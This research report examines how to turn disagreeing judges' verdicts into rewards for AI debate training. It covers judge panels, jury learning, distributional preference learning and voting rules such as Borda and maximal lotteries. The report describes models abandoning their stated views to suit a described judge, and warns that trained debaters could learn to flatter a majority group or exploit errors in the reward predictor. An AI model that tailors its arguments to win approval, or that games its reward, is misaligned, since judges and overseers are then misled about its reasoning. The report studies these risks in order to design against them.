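| Vote weighted by confidence | Uniform | 52.5% → 55.3% | 63.1% → 62.1% |
| Discussion, free to disagree | Uniform | 51.1% → 50.0% | 50.5% → 48.1% |
| Discussion, consensus required | Uniform | 50.8% → 44.0% | Not tested |
| Discussion, free to disagree | Mixed | 59.9% → 63.1% | 61.3% → 64.3% |

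Reading the debate didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of these panels, and neither did adding judges (p ≥ 0.24). Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion (p = 0.022). In the mixed panels of seven, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The mixed panels differed from the uniform ones in their models and demographic descriptions, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The team didn't test voting with mixed panels.

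These averages combine panels with very different accuracy. The majority was right after 95.5% of debates when two of the three voting judges had received the correct general belief, but after only 12.1% when two had received the mistaken one. The two kinds of panel differed only in one judge's instructions. The gap was smaller for human judges, whose majorities were right after 83.3% and 41.7% of debates.

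One of these panels is worse if the question is factual, but on a moral question the same pattern would mean that the reward depends more on which outlook has the extra judge than on what the debaters said.

Discussion also pushed judges towards the majority of their panel. In uniform panels of three that were free to disagree, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the judges had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. This did not reliably move judges towards the correct answer. In the panels free to disagree, judges in the minority changed a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so there the discussion did more to correct mistakes.

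Conformity among judges distorts a reward even when the debate has no correct answer. Suppose the one-group speech wins all three A judges and loses both B judges, for a vote share of 0.6. If the judges then discussed the debate and switched at the rates found in the panels free to disagree, the expected share would rise to about 0.65. The debater would get a higher reward although its speech had persuaded no one else, and the final votes would understate group B's opposition. A designer who wants judges to discuss a debate should therefore record their votes before the discussion.

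The study only used questions with true answers, so it measured whether panels found the truth, not whether they represented people's values fairly. Its debaters also received no training, so they had no chance to adapt to the judges or to the way the votes were combined. A voting rule that does well against untrained debaters may do worse after a model has trained for thousands of debates to win under it.

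### Weighting votes by confidence

In a confidence-weighted vote, a judge who reports a confidence of 90 counts for more than one who reports 60. This was the most accurate method for human judges in the 2026 study, but it reached the right verdict on only two more of the 72 panels than a simple majority did.

There is still some reason to trust people's confidence on factual questions. In the debate and discussion experiments, human judges were correct in 61.3% of all judgments after a debate, and in 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident.

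Model judges' confidence was less informative. Carro and colleagues found that it depended mostly on whether an answer matched the belief assigned in the model's instructions. Judges were about 10 points more confident when the answer matched that belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Judges assigned a mistaken belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Weighting these judges' votes by confidence therefore gives more influence to votes that match their assigned beliefs.

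On a moral question, confidence weighting can also reward a debater for making its supporters more certain. Suppose the one-group speech leaves its 54 supporters in group A with a confidence of 90 and everyone else on the panel of 100 with 60. Weighting then raises its vote share from 0.58 to 0.67, though it has won no extra votes. If the cross-group speech leaves every judge at 60, its weighted share stays at 0.58.

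If the one-group speech also makes its 36 opponents in group B more confident, so that they report 90 as well, its weighted share falls back to 0.59. Confidence weighting therefore favours speeches that excite one group without provoking the other, which is a different skill from persuading both.

### Debaters who know who is judging

A majority reward gives a model a reason to appeal to the largest group, but the model must also be able to do so. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, suggests that models can adjust to a judge when they know what the judge is like.

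The team asked four models for their views on 300 moral and opinion questions, repeating each question in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. It then asked each model which side it would like to argue before a judge described as likely to reject the model's earlier view. For example, one model had put professional duty ahead of retribution, so the team described a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

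All four models frequently abandoned their earlier view and chose the side that suited the judge. They rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge. The difference was significant (p < 0.0001), both in debates and when the model argued alone as a consultant. The two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, switched more often when they faced an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they argued alone.

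Each model was more persuasive when it argued for its earlier view, as measured by Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. But when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against the model's earlier view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 on each measure). A reward based on wins and one based on rated quality could therefore train a model in different directions.

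The advantage in persuasiveness may have come partly from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates, and when the same question came up with different debaters, it picked the same side about 85% of the time. If it shared the debaters' views on many questions, a model arguing for its own view was often arguing for the judge's view too. That is plausible because some of the questions were not very contested, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. The team had also removed many of the harder questions by keeping only those on which every model was consistent.

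This experiment does not prove that voting rewards will produce flattery. The instructions told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and then described that judge, so choosing the judge's side was a sensible way to follow them. Nobody trained the models on the results, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was instructed to stay objective and did not play the described judge, so no model learned whether switching sides would have worked.

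The experiment does show that models already have the skill that a majority reward could strengthen. The models wouldn't need a description of the judges during training. If three of the five judges on every panel came from group A, speeches aimed at group A would win more often, and the model would learn to write more of them. Assigning sides stops a debater from picking the popular answer, but the debater can still choose which moral premises to argue from. For instance, a debater assigned to defend assisted dying could appeal only to personal choice if that won over group A, and never address group B's belief that deliberately ending a life is wrong.

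## Predicting how judges would vote: jury learning and distributional preference learning

Training uses far more debates than people can judge, especially when the model writes several alternative speeches at each turn and every version needs a verdict. People can judge a few thousand debates, and a model trained on their verdicts can predict how they would have voted on the rest.

A designer still has to choose a rule for combining the predicted verdicts, and the choice depends on what the model can predict. A model that is given information about who is voting can predict each judge's verdict, so the designer can calculate a vote share for every group. A model trained on verdicts with no record of who cast them can predict only the overall share, which is 58% for both example speeches. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among annotators (the people who label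 training data), makes a similar distinction between models of individuals and models of the overall spread of labels.

Most reward models reduce pooled data to a single score for each output. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this usually amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count.

If a designer asked a general-purpose model to judge instead of collecting human verdicts, the model's verdicts would match some people's better than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content moderation labels with those of people from different backgrounds. With profiles built from three other datasets, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

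### How jury learning works

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a model that predicts how individual people would rate the toxicity of social media comments. They used 107,620 comments, each with five ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The ratings came from 17,280 annotators, who each rated at least 20 comments. The annotators also gave their gender, race, education, age and political affiliation, and said whether they were parents and whether religion was important to them. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

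The model represents each comment and each annotator with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that it learns during training. A language model turns the comment into a text embedding, so the system can handle comments that nobody has rated. Each group has an embedding learned from all its members, which helps when an annotator has rated only a few comments. Each annotator also has their own embedding, which captures how they differ from others in their groups. A network combines these embeddings to predict the rating the annotator would give the comment. Film recommendation systems work similarly, except that they can usually draw on other viewers' ratings of the same film.

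The designer then fills a jury, by default with 12 seats, and can reserve seats by trait, such as six for conservatives and six for liberals. To rate a comment, the software does the following:

1. It randomly picks an annotator who fits each seat.
2. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the 12 predictions.
3. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages.

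The median limits the influence of a few unusual juries or a few people whose ratings the model predicts badly. It doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake about most jurors.

### How well it predicted people's ratings

Gordon and colleagues compared their model with a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment regardless of who is rating it. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on the 0-to-4 scale.

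| Whose ratings | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the test set | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian annotators | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Jurors drawn for juries that moderators designed | 1.05 | 0.62 |

The standard classifier did much worse for Black annotators than for Asian ones, and jury learning nearly closed that gap. A version of the model given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81 on the whole test set. Group labels account for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest came from identifying the individual annotator. That is a good reason to record a code for each judge as well as the judge's group.

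Some of this gain may not carry over to debates. People differ in how harshly they rate comments in general, and a model can reduce its error just by learning who tends to give high or low ratings. A judge who has to choose a winner can't be harsh on both sides, so learning how harsh each judge is helps less.

Predictions for whole juries were more accurate than predictions for individuals, because some of the errors cancel out. In a test on 550 comments with ten ratings each, the average error was 0.27 with jury learning and 0.41 with the standard classifier.

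The team also asked 18 content moderators from Discord and Reddit to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. The annotators in the dataset were about 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, these juries classified 13.6% of comments differently from the standard classifier. Annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% on the others.

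The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of the moderators' choices. The comparison changed both the model and the mix of annotators, so some classifications may have changed only because jury learning predicts ratings better. A cleaner test would run the same jury-learning model with the moderators' juries and with the original mix of annotators.

### Seats as group weights

In jury learning, the designer must decide how much each group should count, because a group's share of the seats sets its weight, just as the mix of judges does on a real panel. With 60% of the seats for group A, both example speeches have an expected vote share of 0.58. With an evenly split jury, the one-group speech scores 0.50 and the cross-group speech 0.575.

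Equal seats stop the larger group from counting for more, and in this case the evenly split jury prefers the cross-group speech. But the jury's score is still a weighted average, so a debater can make up for losses in one group with gains in the other. A speech that won everyone in group A and only 20% of group B would score 0.60 and beat the cross-group speech.

The median can also hide small improvements if the software rounds each prediction to a yes or no vote. On an evenly split jury of 12, the cross-group speech usually has a median of 7 votes. If the speech improved enough to raise its expected share of votes from 0.575 to 0.60, the median would usually still be 7, and the reward would not change. Averaging the predicted probabilities over all the judges in each group is better for training and removes the need to sample juries.

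Gordon and colleagues also let the jury's composition depend on the subject, for instance by giving women more seats when a comment concerns women's issues. For a debate on assisted dying, a designer might reserve seats for people with terminal illnesses or disabilities. This gives more say to the people a policy affects most, but someone has to decide who they are, and the two sides of the debate may well disagree about that.

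Another feature searches for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a decision. Suppose a jury has seven seats for group A and five for group B, which is as close as 12 seats can come to a 60–40 split. The one-group speech has an expected share of 57%. Moving one seat to group B makes it a tie, and moving a second lowers the share to 43%. The cross-group speech's share never falls below 55%, however the seats are arranged. A designer could use this search to find wins that depend on the jury's make-up, whatever rule sets the reward.

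A designer could assign jury seats to groups based on how often annotators agree, rather than on demographics. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators this way.

### Predicting a range of scores

Often a designer has only pooled data, perhaps because nobody recorded the judges' identities or the judges wanted to stay anonymous. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a model can learn from such data. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but that the model doesn't receive as input, such as the judge's identity, the criterion the judge had in mind, or random inconsistency in the judge's choices.

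In their illustration, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The company trains on pooled feedback, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

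Distributional preference learning gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. In the mean-and-variance version, the model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, or spread, for each speech. It assumes that judges' scores for the speech follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. When a judge prefers speech *a* to speech *b*, the training loss is

−log Φ( (μ<sub>a</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>) / √(σ<sub>a</sub>² + σ<sub>b</sub>²) )

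where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The value of Φ is the model's predicted probability that a judge prefers *a*. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

For example, suppose one speech has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. The difference in means is 0.5, and the combined spread is √(4 + 0.04), or about 2.01. Dividing the difference by the combined spread gives about 0.25, and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that about 60% of judges prefer the first speech.

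Votes on a single pair of speeches can't show how large the spreads are. A 60–40 split would fit equally well if both spreads were 0.2 and the means differed by only 0.07. The model has to learn the spreads from comparisons with other speeches. Against a much stronger speech, with a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.2, a speech with a mean of 1 would win about 16% of judges if its spread were 2, but almost none if its spread were 0.2.

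Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always tell from comparisons alone, even unlimited ones, which option has the higher average score. In their example, half the judges give a speech a score of 3, half give it −1, and everyone gives the alternative 0. The votes split evenly, and the speech has the higher average, 1. The votes would also split evenly if the two halves gave the speech 1 and −3, but its average would then be −1, lower than the alternative's.

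The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a set of evenly spaced scores, ten in the experiment, and predicts a probability for each. The predicted chance that speech *a* beats speech *b* is the chance that a score drawn for *a* is higher than one drawn for *b*, with ties counting as half. This version can represent a speech that many judges love, many hate, and few place in between, whereas a bell curve would put the most judges in the middle.

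The team also defined a diagnostic, r², which estimates how much of the variation in scores depends on the outputs. It divides the variance of the outputs' mean scores by the sum of that variance and the average variance of each output's scores. If the mean scores of speeches have a variance of 1 and the scores within each speech have an average variance of 3, then r² is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and the other 75% of the variation comes from hidden context. On moral debates, a low r² would suggest that verdicts depend more on the judge than on the speech, though careless judging would lower it too.

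### Risk-averse scoring

A designer can penalise divisive speeches by using a low percentile of the predicted scores as the reward, instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this risk-averse optimisation.

In the example above, the 10th percentile lies 1.28 spreads below the mean. That is −1.56 for the speech with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, and 0.24 for the speech with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. The first speech would win a vote by about 60% to 40%, but risk-averse scoring gives the second a higher reward.

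The same rule can favour a dull speech that few judges like. A speech with a mean of −1 and a spread of 0.2 has a 10th percentile of −1.26, which beats the divisive speech's −1.56, even though the model predicts that 84% of judges would prefer the divisive speech. Risk-averse scoring may therefore teach debaters to avoid anything that some judges would object to, including points that matter to the question.

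Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of paired replies from an AI assistant. People had labelled half the pairs by which reply was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless. At first, the models could predict from the user's request which criterion applied, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the other criterion. They then trained reward models on the mixture without indicating which criterion each label used.

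The models were tested on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one reply was safe and the other harmful. The risk-averse versions scored replies by the 1st percentile.

| Reward model trained on the mixture | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful reply on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
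| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores did not help by itself. Both distributional models preferred the harmful reply more often than the single-score model did, until the team scored replies by a low percentile of the predicted range. With this risk-averse scoring, the categorical model preferred the harmful reply in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the single-score model. The change slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary requests.

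The diagnostic also worked as intended: r² was lowest on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. For the mean-and-variance models, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical models, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A designer should compare r² only between models of the same type, since the two types gave quite different values on the same data.

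This experiment resembles the choice between the two example speeches, because a harmful reply can score well on one criterion and badly on the other. But the team tested only which reply each reward model scored higher. They did not train a chatbot on those scores, so the results don't show what a model would learn over thousands of training steps with a low percentile as its reward.

### Why a low percentile may not represent a group

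A low percentile doesn't protect the same people in every debate, because the judges at the bottom of the range change from speech to speech. The one-group speech loses 42 votes, 36 of them from group B. The cross-group speech also loses 42, but 24 of those come from group A. Raising the low end of the range would usually mean appealing to group B for the first speech and group A for the second.

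The percentile can also fail to reflect a small group's low scores. If five judges on a panel of 100 give a speech the lowest possible score, the tenth-lowest score still comes from another judge. In the mean-and-variance version, the percentile may not match any judge's score, because it comes from a fitted bell curve and not from the scores people would give.

The spread also includes plain inconsistency. If a speech is hard to follow and judges vote almost at random, pooled data can make it look as divisive as a speech that splits them by moral outlook. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to use annotators' backgrounds to separate systematic disagreement from mistakes and bad-faith labels before training. This requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to, and a designer with that information can also predict each group's vote share directly.

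### Later tests of both methods

Distributional preference learning did less well on disagreements that arose naturally than on those built into the data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had compared or rated each pair of chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each reply had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

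The team measured how often each reward model agreed with individual annotators about which reply was better, and how well it identified divisive pairs. The second measure is the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Spotting divisive pairs, MultiPref | Spotting divisive pairs, HelpSteer2 |
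|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised loss | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-point rating classifier | – | 65.9% | – | 0.648 |

The single-score model was slightly worse than guessing at spotting divisive pairs. A model trained with the original mean-and-variance loss did better, but its accuracy fell to little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues then revised the loss to use ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, and to account for the same person giving similar replies similar scores. The revised loss raised accuracy again and made the model better at spotting disagreement. This suggests that debate ballots should let judges declare a tie or say how much better one side argued.

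Even the best model was far from reliable at this, with a score of 0.648. The causes of disagreement were also very different from those in a moral debate. In a sample of divisive pairs from HelpSteer2, length contributed to 44% of disagreements and formatting to 32%. Typical questions were whether to give a gold or a silver necklace and how two styles of hot pot differ. A model that learns to recognise these disagreements may not recognise one over whether deliberately ending a life is always wrong.

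Jury learning has had mixed results too. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own model and several others on five datasets, covering toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations and how doctors talk to patients. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods. It did much worse on toxicity, even though the comments were the same 107,620 that Gordon and colleagues had used.

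One possible explanation is that Xu and colleagues tested the models on more people who were absent from the training data. In the toxicity dataset, only 40% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets. They gave all unfamiliar annotators the same default embedding, which contains no information about the individual. They also rebuilt jury learning with a different language model, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

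Xu and colleagues also asked four language models to rate texts as a person with a given background would. On three of the datasets, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, was more accurate than a baseline that always predicted the average rating. On politeness and doctor communication, none of the four beat that baseline. Adding such model-generated ratings to the training data helped on some datasets but not others. This fits the COVID-19 experiment, in which giving AI judges a description of a person didn't make them vote more like that person.

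None of this work involved moral debates. Xu and colleagues say their method is untested on moral reasoning, and the other experiments used short comments, emails or chatbot replies.

### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, take another approach to pooled data by training several weighted reward functions that together reproduce how people's preferences split. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the functions that score one output higher have a total weight equal to the fraction of people who prefer it. For example, if 58% of people prefer one speech to another, the functions that score that speech higher should have a total weight of 0.58.

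The method needs several votes on each pair, but not the voters' identities. The first function learns to match the observed vote shares as well as it can. Each later function learns from the errors that remain, and the software then adjusts all the weights. Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of functions is enough, since the number needed to bring the average squared error below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

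On four datasets of paired outputs, sets of two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single function could, and the gains levelled off at around six functions. However, the single function in this comparison always predicted a 100% vote for the majority's choice. For a 58–42 split, that gives a squared error of 0.42², or about 0.18. A single model trained to predict percentages could avoid most of that error, so a designer who wants only the overall vote share doesn't need a set of reward functions.

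Using several functions helps because each one ranks all outputs consistently, somewhat like a judge with a settled outlook. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a designer can't identify the real groups of judges from pooled votes, because many different populations would produce the same vote shares. Rewarding debaters for winning over all the functions therefore may not reward them for winning over every real group.

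The example speeches show why. Each wins 58% of the panel against the same opponent, and at least two calibrated sets of functions match those votes exactly. One set has a function with weight 0.58 that backs both speeches and another with weight 0.42 that rejects both. The other set has a function with weight 0.16 that backs both speeches and two with weight 0.42 that each back a different one, so every function backs at least one speech. Neither set resembles groups A and B, and a reward based on gaining every function's backing would depend on which set the training happened to find.

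Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often while keeping the set roughly calibrated. This makes sense if those functions would give high scores to things that almost everyone rejects, but on a moral question it could remove a small minority's outlook. For example, if 10% of people disagreed with the other 90% about everything, the function representing them would disagree with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time.

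They caution that pairwise calibration may not suit highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the public's views. That concern applies less to debate, where the functions would stand in for judges and the debaters would argue assigned sides.

### What debate transcripts would require

Jury learning would require repeated verdicts from the same judges. The annotators in the toxicity dataset gave about 31 ratings each. If 200 judges each ruled on 30 debates, they would produce 6,000 verdicts, or five for each of 1,200 debates. At 11 minutes per debate, as in the COVID-19 experiment, this would take about 1,100 hours. A large AI company could afford that, but it would have only about 1% as many ratings as Gordon and colleagues had. The text model would also have to read whole debates, whereas theirs read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of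 words) at a time.

Earlier research reviewed in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that even a few labels per person, on highly controversial items, could make predictions much better than a general model's. A designer could therefore have each new judge begin with the most divisive debates. The predictor could also be shown a judge's past verdicts as examples when it makes a prediction. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that uses example preferences in this way and also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. The model assumes that all the examples reflect one shared criterion, which is more plausible for one judge's verdicts than for a whole panel's.

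Distributional preference learning would not need to know which judge gave each verdict, but it would need many comparisons that connect different speeches. A verdict compares speeches for opposite sides, while training has to choose between alternative speeches for the same side. Some judges would therefore have to compare those alternatives directly, or the alternatives would have to face the same opponents. If judges say only which side won, the predicted spread of a speech's scores will also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

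With either method, the predictor could look accurate but be useless for training. Judges' prior beliefs strongly affect how they rate arguments, so a model might predict most verdicts correctly by assuming that every judge votes for the side they already favoured. It would then give every alternative speech for a side the same reward, and the debater would learn nothing. Smaller errors can also matter. The jury-level error of 0.27 in the toxicity study is about 7% of the rating scale, roughly the size of the gap between the example speeches on an evenly split jury (0.50 and 0.575). Errors on two speeches from the same debate would probably partly cancel, but nobody has measured how much.

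A better test is whether the predictor can identify which of two alternative speeches for the same side wins more votes from real judges. Reliably distinguishing a speech that wins 60% of votes from one that wins 50% takes nearly 400 judges per speech, so it is more practical to test hundreds of pairs with a few judges each and check whether the predicted differences match the real ones on average. The designer should do this separately for each group of judges, since a predictor can do well overall while being wrong about the smaller group. The designer should also repeat the test with fresh verdicts during training, because the debaters' speeches will change and may come to exploit the predictor's errors.

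## Ranking many arguments: Borda count, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries

The vote shares so far compare each speech with a single opponent. But a speech that does well against one opponent may do badly against another, and different groups may rank the same speeches in different orders. Social choice theory studies rules that combine conflicting rankings into one ranking or one choice. It mostly deals with voters and candidates, which here are judges and speeches.

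Suppose 100 judges compare three speeches in favour of assisted dying. Speech *a* argues only from personal choice. Speech *b* argues that strict safeguards can protect vulnerable patients, and speech *c* makes the same case less well. The 60 judges in group A rank them *a*, *b*, *c*. The 40 judges in group B rank them *b*, *c*, *a*.

In direct comparisons, 60 judges prefer *a* to both *b* and *c*, and all 100 prefer *b* to *c*. Speech *a* resembles the one-group speech because the larger group ranks it first and the smaller group ranks it last. Every judge ranks speech *b* first or second.

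### Bradley–Terry models and the Borda count

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. It gives each speech *y* a score *r*(*y*) and predicts that a judge will prefer *y* to *z* with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))</sup>)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

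Because each speech has only one score, the model can't represent two groups with opposite preferences. When the designer pools their votes, it has to compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores put speeches in the order of their Borda counts. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this voting rule in the 18th century. In this setting, a speech's Borda score is its average chance of beating a randomly chosen rival:

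- *a*: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- *b*: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- *c*: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

The compromise, *b*, wins.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, gives a short proof that a speech with a higher Borda score also has a higher Bradley–Terry score. If the Bradley–Terry model underestimates how often a speech wins on average, raising the speech's score improves the fit, and if the model overestimates it, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the predicted average must therefore equal the actual average, which is the Borda score. The predicted average rises with a speech's Bradley–Terry score by the same formula for every speech, so the two scores rank speeches in the same order.

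For the three speeches, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for *a*, 1.55 for *b* and 0 for *c*.

| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first speech | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 60% | 42% |
| *a* against *c* | 60% | 78% |
| *b* against *c* | 100% | 82% |

The model's prediction is wrong for every pair of speeches, but its predictions for each speech average to the correct value. For example, it predicts 42% and 78% for *a*, which average to the correct 60%. It also predicts that *b* would beat *a*, although most judges prefer *a*.

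Borda count can pass over the option that a majority ranks first. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wants. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broadly acceptable outputs over ones with narrower majority support, but that critics think it rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours and red wins under Borda even though three of them like blue best, a result the paper treats as counterintuitive. On a contested moral question, a designer might welcome a win for the majority's second choice.

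Even so, Borda is not a cross-group rule, because it counts how many judges prefer a speech, regardless of their group. Suppose judges compare the one-group and cross-group speeches directly, and everyone in group A prefers the one-group speech while everyone in group B prefers the cross-group speech. The one-group speech then wins 60% of votes against the cross-group speech and 58% against their common opponent, for a Borda score of 0.59. The cross-group speech wins 40% and 58%, for a score of 0.49.

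### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Developers often collect several votes on each pair of speeches and keep only the majority's choice, treating the other votes as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's rule, which ranks speeches by the fraction of rivals they beat by majority. Each comparison now counts as unanimous, so a speech's average win rate becomes that fraction.

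Speech *a* beats two rivals, *b* beats one and *c* beats none, so the winner changes from *b* to *a*. A designer who wants the reward model to learn from dissenting judges should therefore train it on individual verdicts, or on the percentage of judges who voted each way.

### How rivals change the Borda winner

Speech *b* wins under Borda because it does so well against *c*. All the judges prefer *b* to *c*, while only 60% prefer *a* to *c*, so *b* does 40 percentage points better than *a* against *c*. Against any other rival, *a* does 10 points better than *b*, if a speech is counted as tying with itself. For example, *a* wins 60% of votes against *b*, while *b* ties with itself at 50%.

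The two advantages balance when *c* makes up exactly 20% of the speeches in the comparison pool, and *b* wins only if *c* is more common than that. If *a* and *b* are equally common, *c* must appear more than half as often as *a* for *b* to win. The winner can therefore change with how often a weak speech appears, even if no judge changes their mind.

This matters because language models often write the same argument in several different ways. Suppose the pool contains four near-identical versions of *a*, one *b* and one *c*. Speech *c* is now only a sixth of the pool, so *a* wins. Speech *a* also wins if the pool contains four versions of *b*, one *a* and one *c*, so adding copies of *b* can make *b* lose. Adding poor imitations of *b*, like *c*, helps *b* win.

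*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity in about 100,000 votes from LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons of their answers. Adding ten copies of another chatbot to the data could raise a chatbot's rank, typically by one to seven places and in one case from 19th to 4th.

One remedy is to give near-duplicates less weight. Halpern and colleagues describe a method in which each output's weight depends on how much of the range of possible outputs lies closer to it than to any other output in the pool. Ten paraphrases of one argument would together get roughly the weight of a single speech. But the designer has to choose how to measure similarity. Two speeches with nearly the same wording may differ on a moral premise that matters a great deal to the judges.

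### Voting cycles and maximal lotteries

Majority comparisons don't always produce a winner. Suppose a different panel of 100 judges has three groups:

- 40 judges rank the speeches *a*, *b*, *c*.
- 35 judges rank them *b*, *c*, *a*.
- 25 judges rank them *c*, *a*, *b*.

Now 65 judges prefer *a* to *b*, 75 prefer *b* to *c*, and 60 prefer *c* to *a*. Each judge has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Each speech beats one rival, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. *b* has the highest Borda score, at 0.55, against 0.525 for *a* and 0.425 for *c*.

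A maximal lottery handles cycles by choosing a speech at random, with probabilities that no other speech or mixture of speeches can beat on average. To find them, let the margin of one speech over another be the share of judges who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. Here *a* beats *b* by 0.30, *b* beats *c* by 0.50, and *c* beats *a* by 0.20. In a three-way cycle, each speech's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

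| Speech | Probability in the maximal lottery | Lottery's average margin against this speech |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 50% | 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0 |
| *b* | 20% | 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.50) = 0 |
| *c* | 30% | 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0 |

Borda's winner, *b*, is the speech that the lottery chooses least often.

A speech that beats every other by majority is a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always chooses it. On the original panel, the lottery therefore chooses *a* every time, although 40 judges rank it last. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that this happens however small the majority is. With two options, one with 50.1% support is always chosen.

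A small change in the mix of judges can also change the lottery sharply. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of users and three AI models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. If 51% of users speak English, the lottery always chooses model 1. If 49% do, it chooses models 1 and 3 about half the time each and almost never chooses model 2.

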